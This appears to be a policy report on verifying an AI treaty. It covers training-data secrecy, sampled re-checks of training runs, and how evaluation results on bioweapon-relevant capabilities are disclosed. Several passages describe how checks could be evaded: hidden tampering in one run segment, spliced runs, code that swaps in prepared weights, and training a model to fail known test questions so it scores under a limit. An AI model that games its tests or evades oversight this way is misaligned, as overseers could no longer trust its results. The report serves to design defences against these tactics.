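A publisher may allow a developer to train on its books but not to give copies to anyone else, including inspectors. A developer that never had permission has another reason to fear inspection, because the records could become evidence against it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. An inspector bound to secrecy could not tell an author that his book was in a training set. The treaty should keep that restriction, since developers would otherwise resist inspections that have nothing to do with copyright. But it should also state that a court can still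 order the developer to produce its own records.

A defence ministry that gives a developer intelligence reports for training may have received some of them from an ally, which would expect to be asked before an international inspector saw them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would vary the verification method according to how sensitive a site is for national security. If no available method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. This would protect the secrets completely, but few defence ministries would agree to it.

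### Data protection law and moving data abroad

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would affect an inspection even if the inspection body had its headquarters in The Hague, because the regulation restricts transfers of personal data to international organisations as well as to countries outside the European Economic Area. A transfer is lawful if the European Commission has decided that the organisation protects data adequately. The Commission made its first decision of this kind in July 2025, for the European Patent Organisation. A transfer can also be lawful under a binding agreement with suitable safeguards, including rights that individuals can enforce. The regulation makes an exception for important reasons of public interest, but regulators read it narrowly, and it would be a weak basis for routine inspections.

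The developer also needs a legal ground for showing the data to anyone. It could not realistically ask millions of people for consent, but a law requiring it to cooperate with inspectors could provide one. Health data need a stronger justification. The inspection body would probably be immune from lawsuits, so the legal risk would fall on the developer. Regulators can fine the developer up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for an unlawful transfer.

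China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A treaty inspector may not count as either, but companies also generally need a government security assessment before exporting data that China classes as important. An American rule in force since April 2025 restricts deals that would give China and several other countries access to large amounts of health, genetic or other sensitive data about Americans.

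Treaties can overcome many of these obstacles. The American rule exempts what an international agreement authorises, and China's law on personal information allows for treaty provisions on exports. An AI treaty should therefore state what inspectors may examine and for what purpose. In Europe it would also need the safeguards for individuals.

Keeping the data in the country where they are stored avoids most of the export rules. However, an inspector who reads a patient's file on a screen in Paris still learns its contents, and European regulators might treat that as a transfer to her organisation. Having software read the sample and report only on the sample as a whole is safer. Baker and colleagues suggest checks the software could run, such as comparing word frequencies with those normal for that type of text, or tracing examples to a public collection.

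Even a fingerprint can reveal a short record, because someone can guess the contents. There are only 10 billion possible ten-digit telephone numbers, and a good graphics card can compute all their fingerprints in seconds and look for a match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before computing its fingerprint, and keeping that number secret.

Developers also have to delete some training data, for example when a licence expires or a person exercises a right to have information about them erased. After that, nobody can repeat the training exactly. Baker and colleagues propose keeping data only briefly, perhaps for days, or having the developer keep a random sample that the inspector chooses by fingerprint. The body should therefore check a run soon after it ends. The developer could then delete the data, and the body would keep only the fingerprints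 and the result.

### Checking a run by sample

Suppose a developer divides a training run into 10,000 segments. For each segment it keeps the starting checkpoint, the data, the settings and the final checkpoint. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested a check of such records on small models. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, had earlier proposed doing this kind of check on an isolated computer that both sides trust. An inspection could combine the two ideas:

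1. The developer computes a fingerprint for every segment, combines them into one short code and gives the code to the inspector. If it changes a segment later, the code no longer matches.
2. Each side seals a random number in an envelope. They open the envelopes together, and the two numbers determine which 300 segments to check.
3. The developer loads those segments onto the trusted computer at its own site, and the computer confirms that they match the code.
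4. The computer repeats the training in each segment and compares the result with the declared final checkpoint.
5. The inspector learns how many segments matched. Both sides then watch staff erase the computer.

If the developer falsified 1% of the segments, each draw has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that all 300 draws miss is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Her chances fall quickly if the developer falsified less:

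| Falsified segments out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

Repeating 300 segments takes 3% of the computing work of the original run. The run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations described earlier used 100,000 chips for about a month, so repeating 3% of it would take a trusted computer with 1,000 chips almost three months. Choi and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the inspector's computing work. The developer repeats a chosen segment on its own chips and saves checkpoints more often, and the inspector then checks only some of the shorter pieces.

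Storing 10,000 checkpoints of a 1-terabyte model would also take at least 10,000 terabytes. In Nguyen and colleagues' design, the developer commits to one stage of the run at a time and deletes whatever the inspector has not chosen, which reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But once the developer has seen all 300 draws, it can fake the rest of the run without risk of being caught. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, here 3%, so that the developer cannot use earlier draws to predict later ones.

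Their experiments support the arithmetic fairly well. They checked ten segments per run. When a tenth of a run was fake, the formula predicted that at most 35% of runs would pass, and between 31% and 49% did. When half was fake, none passed. In one case, a partly fake segment passed because most of its steps were genuine and the computer had to tolerate small differences between honest repetitions. The best detector using statistics that the trainer reported about the run did little better than chance at identifying fakes. However, the largest model had only about 500,000 weights, and they did not try to design a forgery specifically to pass the check.

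### What sampling misses

A developer that wants to plant a hidden behaviour in a model may need to tamper with only one segment, which 300 checks would probably miss. It could also splice two runs together, so that only the join is false. To make this harder, the inspector can compare the fingerprints of all 10,000 segments to confirm that each segment starts from the checkpoint where the previous one ended, and that the last checkpoint matches the model the developer registered. For the same reason, Baker and colleagues recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment.

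One such test relies on a finding by Choi and colleagues that a language model does unusually well on examples it has just seen, then gradually loses this advantage. An inspector can use this to check whether the developer trained on the declared data at the declared time. Testing 1% of the data adds about 1.3% to the computation the run requires. But the test can't find undeclared data, because the inspector does not know which examples to try. When the researchers added undeclared computer code equal to 5% of one segment, the test did not detect it, but repeating the segment did.

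An accurate record can also describe a dishonest program. Baker and colleagues imagine code that appears to train a model but copies in weights that the developer prepared earlier and disguised as data. If the trusted computer reran this code, it would get exactly the declared result. They propose that the developer divide its code into the standard steps of training, with the inspector's own program connecting them, so that no step can simply overwrite the weights.

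Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, poses another problem. Choi and colleagues' method requires the developer to fix the order of the data beforehand, but in reinforcement learning the model produces data during training. This gap is serious because leading developers now use reinforcement learning heavily.

Sampling declared records also can't reveal a run that the developer never declared. Shavit proposed that chips save fingerprints of the weights in their memory at random moments. Inspectors would examine a random selection of chips, and the developer would have to match every fingerprint to a declared run. He estimated that about 232 inspectors could examine enough of the world's chips to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a month of its end. This assumes that governments know who owns the chips and that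 the chips have the necessary security features, which many older ones lack. Developers would also have to keep records of small runs, because a fragment of a model does not show how large the run was, and those records would give the body more secrets to protect.

Some important work is too small to find this way. Scher cites research suggesting that developers could have used fewer than eight H100 chips to work out about half of the new methods behind two leading models. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that watching chips can catch forbidden work while it is running, whereas auditing declared runs finds a false declaration only afterwards.

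### Where ordinary storage is enough

Classification and locked storage should adequately protect records of chip use. These records resemble the production figures that the OPCW already holds, and most lose their value within a few years. The body can also safely store fingerprints, signed lists and short summaries of a run, such as its dates and total operations.

The right way to handle full logs and settings is less clear. The OPCW's strictest handling rules would probably stop a casual thief from getting them, but inspectors could still remember a useful setting. The inspection body should normally read logs and settings through supervised software at the developer's site, and take away an extract only to settle a specific dispute.

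Code should stay on site because it is easy to copy and immediately useful to a rival. Checkpoints should stay too, under the rule for unpublished weights, since the last one is the finished model and many earlier ones will be nearly as good.

The main problem with storing training data is legal, and better security would not solve it. Even a perfectly secure archive in The Hague could hold a patient's records unlawfully, or hold a publisher's material in breach of its licence. The body should keep raw data only if the treaty and the relevant national law both allow it, and then only the examples needed to prove a violation.

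Keeping so much evidence at the developer's site makes it easier for some of it to disappear. If the treaty allowed one of the 300 sampled segments to be missing, a developer that had falsified 1% of the run could claim to have lost a fake segment when it was sampled. The chance of catching the developer would fall from 95% to about 80%. But allowing no missing segments would penalize honest developers. If they lose one segment in 1,000 to failed drives, about a quarter of them would be missing at least one of the 300. The treaty should therefore require a second copy on separate drives at the same site, and count a segment as false if the developer can produce neither copy.

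## Protecting evaluation results

An AI verification body can leave model weights and training data at the developer's site, but it must share evaluation results with governments, because they would create the body to get those results. If a test shows that a model could help someone make a pathogen, the people at risk have a strong claim to know, and most of them live outside the developer's country.

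### Five parts of a result

Suppose evaluators ask a model 200 questions about practical problems in growing a dangerous virus. It refuses most of them at first, so they look for a way past the refusals. The model then answers 120 correctly, and the agreed limit is 100. The verdict is that the model exceeded the limit, and the score is 60%. The transcripts contain every question and answer. The elicitation method, meaning how the evaluators drew out the model's ability, includes the wording that worked and any extra training or software they used. The evaluators hope to reuse the test questions and marking guide on the next model.

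| Part | Whom release harms | Whom secrecy harms |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The developer, and the public if criminals learn which model to try | Customers, other governments and anyone at risk |
| Score | The developer, whose rivals can compare models | Governments that want to know how close a model is to the limit |
| Transcripts | The public, if they contain usable weapons advice | The developer, which needs them to find the fault |
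| Elicitation method | Everyone who relies on the safeguards it defeats | Other developers with the same weakness, and governments judging the test |
| Test questions | Everyone who relies on later tests | The developer, which cannot challenge a bad question |

Governments need to know something about the elicitation method to interpret a low score. A score of 10% could mean that the model knows very little about viruses, or that the evaluators gave up after the first refusals. The body can tell governments how long the evaluators tried and what kinds of techniques they used, without revealing the wording that worked.

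Test questions have to stay secret from the developer being inspected, just as the questions IAEA inspectors planned to ask in Iran had to stay secret from Iran. A developer facing this test wants a low score. Suppose it learns 50 of the 200 questions and trains the model to get them wrong. If the model still answers 60% of the other 150 correctly, it gets 90 right in total. Its score falls from 60% to 45%, which is under the limit, although it knows as much about viruses as before.

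If the evaluators run the test on the developer's computers, the developer can see every question. A jointly controlled room would prevent this, but elsewhere the evaluators should assume that the developer knows any question they have already used. They can also mix old questions with new ones and compare the scores. If the model answers 60 of 100 new questions correctly but only 30 of 100 equally difficult old ones, the gap is far too large to be chance.

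Secret questions can be unfair to a developer, since some may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the marking guide. The body could let an outside biologist accepted by both sides check the questions. It could also show the developer the questions it no longer plans to use.

### How evaluators keep secrets now

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers testing it can see its answers. New employees practise handling awkward questions in mock conversations.

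METR also warns its staff that saying they do *not* have access to something can give a secret away, because a listener can work out the rest by elimination. An AI body would have the same problem if it announced good results at once and held back bad ones, because people could infer from its silence that a model was dangerous. It should therefore normally wait the same number of days after every test before publishing anything.

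Hackers have already targeted METR. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of METR's network exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

Government evaluators publish less about their arrangements. The UK AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that developers could not manipulate its tests, and would publish only some results. The institute relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily. In August 2024, its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to new models before and after release.

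Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to the model and its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and request only data that are strictly necessary. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under a confidentiality arrangement. But Article 92 does not require the Commission to publish its findings, so the Act protects the developer's secrets more clearly than the public's interest in the result.

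### The unpublished American framework

In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to models for testing for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that the White House has since decided to keep the scheme secret, and that within days of the order the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

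In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Homeland Security Newswire), Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluators are competent or whether a company won approval through political connections. He accepts that some details could help cyberattackers, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model.

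De Mooy compares the scheme with export controls. For decades the US government has published the technical limits that trigger a review, such as the length of an encryption key, while classifying its methods of assessment. She wants officials to publish yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long they took and what they decided, and to announce promptly when a review leads to a restriction. She also wants the developer to receive written reasons and be able to appeal to another authority. None of this would require the government to release a transcript or a test question, so it is hard to see how it would harm national security.

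### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and within days OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". According to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, both companies were still privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports.

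Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had begun work inside the company. Six METR employees have company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, except to customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. The terms vary a good deal:

| Evaluator and developer | What the developer can remove | What the evaluator can publish | If they disagree |
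|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Narrowly defined confidential details | Its findings, without approval | METR can publicly question a redaction |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anything, since it approves the text | Only what Anthropic approves | Anthropic decides |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Two reports; what employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence | Apollo can explain how the limits affected its conclusions |
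| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Results for released models only | Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives, then to a board committee |

The strictest publication terms apply to SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic may expand SecureBio's rights after that review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors. That is a good reason to check a biosecurity report for dangerous details, but a weaker reason to require the company's approval of the report's conclusion.

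Disputes over redactions stay within OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the board committee as independent, and the committee will also receive the unredacted report. This helps protect against executives who want to hide a finding, but nobody outside OpenAI can order it to lift a redaction. Transluce can publicly report which access requests OpenAI refused, and it takes no payment for the work.

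Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but concludes that the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can choose which of its employees Apollo may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Apollo's announcement confirms this restriction.

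In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay is reasonable for a dangerous weakness, provided the developer cannot extend it by itself.

### A model that helps with a biological weapon

Suppose the model that answered 120 virus questions is already on sale in most countries, and its developer has not published the weights. An AI body has to decide whom to tell about the result first, and whether to repeat the test before telling anyone.

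A single alarming result may well be wrong. Suppose 2% of models exceed the limit, and the test detects 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 18 correctly and 49 by mistake, so about 27% of flagged models exceed the limit. If a second team retests the flagged models with new questions and the same error rates, and its mistakes are independent of the first team's, about 87% of the models flagged twice exceed the limit. The body should tell the developer and its government before the second test, because blocking some biology answers for a few days does little harm if the alarm is false. It should wait for the second result before alerting everyone else.

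| When | Who hears | What they receive | What the body holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | Developer | Verdict, score, elicitation method and transcripts of the failure | Unused questions and the marking guide |
| Same day | Developer's government | Verdict, score and a general description of the weakness | Transcripts, though its specialists can read them at the developer's site |
| Day 3, if the second team agrees | All member states | The same, with a list of where the model is on sale and what the developer has done | Transcripts and the wording that defeats the safeguards |
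| Day 30 | Public | Verdict, how serious the danger was and how the developer responded | Anything that would help someone repeat the result |

Some member states may be tempted to use the model themselves, and the warning could leak. If five officials in each of 192 governments read it, the chance of a leak within 30 days is about 8%, using the hypothetical leak rate from earlier. A leak would reveal to criminals which model to try, but not how to get past its safeguards, and the developer should have blocked the answers by then. Meanwhile, governments can ask companies that make DNA to order to check suspicious requests more closely. The warning is therefore worth the risk, but sending every government the transcripts would not be.

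Security researchers who find a flaw in software often give its maker 90 days before they publish. Thirty days should be enough here, because the developer runs the model on its own computers and can change its answers within hours. If people are already exploiting the weakness, the body should warn the public at once. If the developer refuses to act, member states should be able to bring the publication date forward.

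The schedule would be different for a model with published weights, because the developer could not repair copies that other people had downloaded. Governments would still need a few days' warning, but further delay would mostly protect the developer's reputation.

Under Transluce's terms, the public would not be told about a model that the developer uses only internally. Criminals would have to steal the model or recruit an employee to use it, so naming it publicly would help them more than it would help anyone else. The body should still tell member states about it and count the case in its yearly public figures without naming the developer.

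### Whether developers could hide danger

A developer could call almost any embarrassing finding a trade secret or a security risk. In Reuters' October report, a source who knew of the companies' past dealings with evaluators said that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

Anthropic's August risk report is a useful test because METR read both the public and private versions. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version, in which the company put its central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's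 indicators.

METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but judged that the company's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so this is not evidence that the company lied. But the sentence left out a doubt that readers would have wanted to know about, and they learned of it only because an outsider had seen both texts.

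METR also assessed the acceleration itself. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons may be sincere, but outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

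A developer can also keep a finding from the public without redacting anything. In a pilot study early in 2026, METR let Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI withdraw silently at any point before they approved the release of their information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges this. It also acknowledges that METR's staff left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The staff said their need for good relations with the companies had affected such decisions.

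The main answer to this objection is a duty to report danger even without anyone's consent. Older agreements include similar duties. The CWC requires the Technical Secretariat to tell the Executive Council about doubts over compliance that it could not resolve with the state concerned. The International Health Regulations require a government to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak as a possible international emergency. If the government refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough, the WHO can share what it knows with other states.

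California has the beginnings of such a duty for AI. Its law on advanced models, SB 53, requires developers to report certain critical incidents to the state within 15 days, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers may redact the safety documents they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the originals for five years. The law defines an incident mainly as actual harm or a loss of control, so the virus test would not count as one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) supports the law's approach but says California must still ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

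An AI treaty should require the head of the body to send the verdict, the score and a general description to all members on the dates in the table if a model exceeds an agreed limit, even if the developer or its government objects. The duty should not cover the transcripts or the elicitation method, because developers would accept a narrow duty more easily. The body should also report scores just under the limit, in case evaluators have marked borderline answers leniently to avoid a dispute.

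This duty could make developers less willing to allow tests, so the body must choose the models and dates itself and report any refusal or sudden withdrawal.

A conclusion presented without its evidence will not always persuade people. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems would try to escape human control. Governments would need to see much more of the evidence behind a conclusion on that question. The virus test is easier to trust without its transcripts, because outside biologists can check the questions and a second team can repeat the test.

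Weapons advice should stay secret indefinitely, but redactions for commercial reasons should lapse after about a year unless an independent panel that has read the unredacted original renews them. McCandlish's roadmap argument concerns a case between these two, since methods that speed up AI research could be both commercially valuable and dangerous. The panel could reasonably keep the methods secret while releasing the estimate of the speedup and its margin of error.
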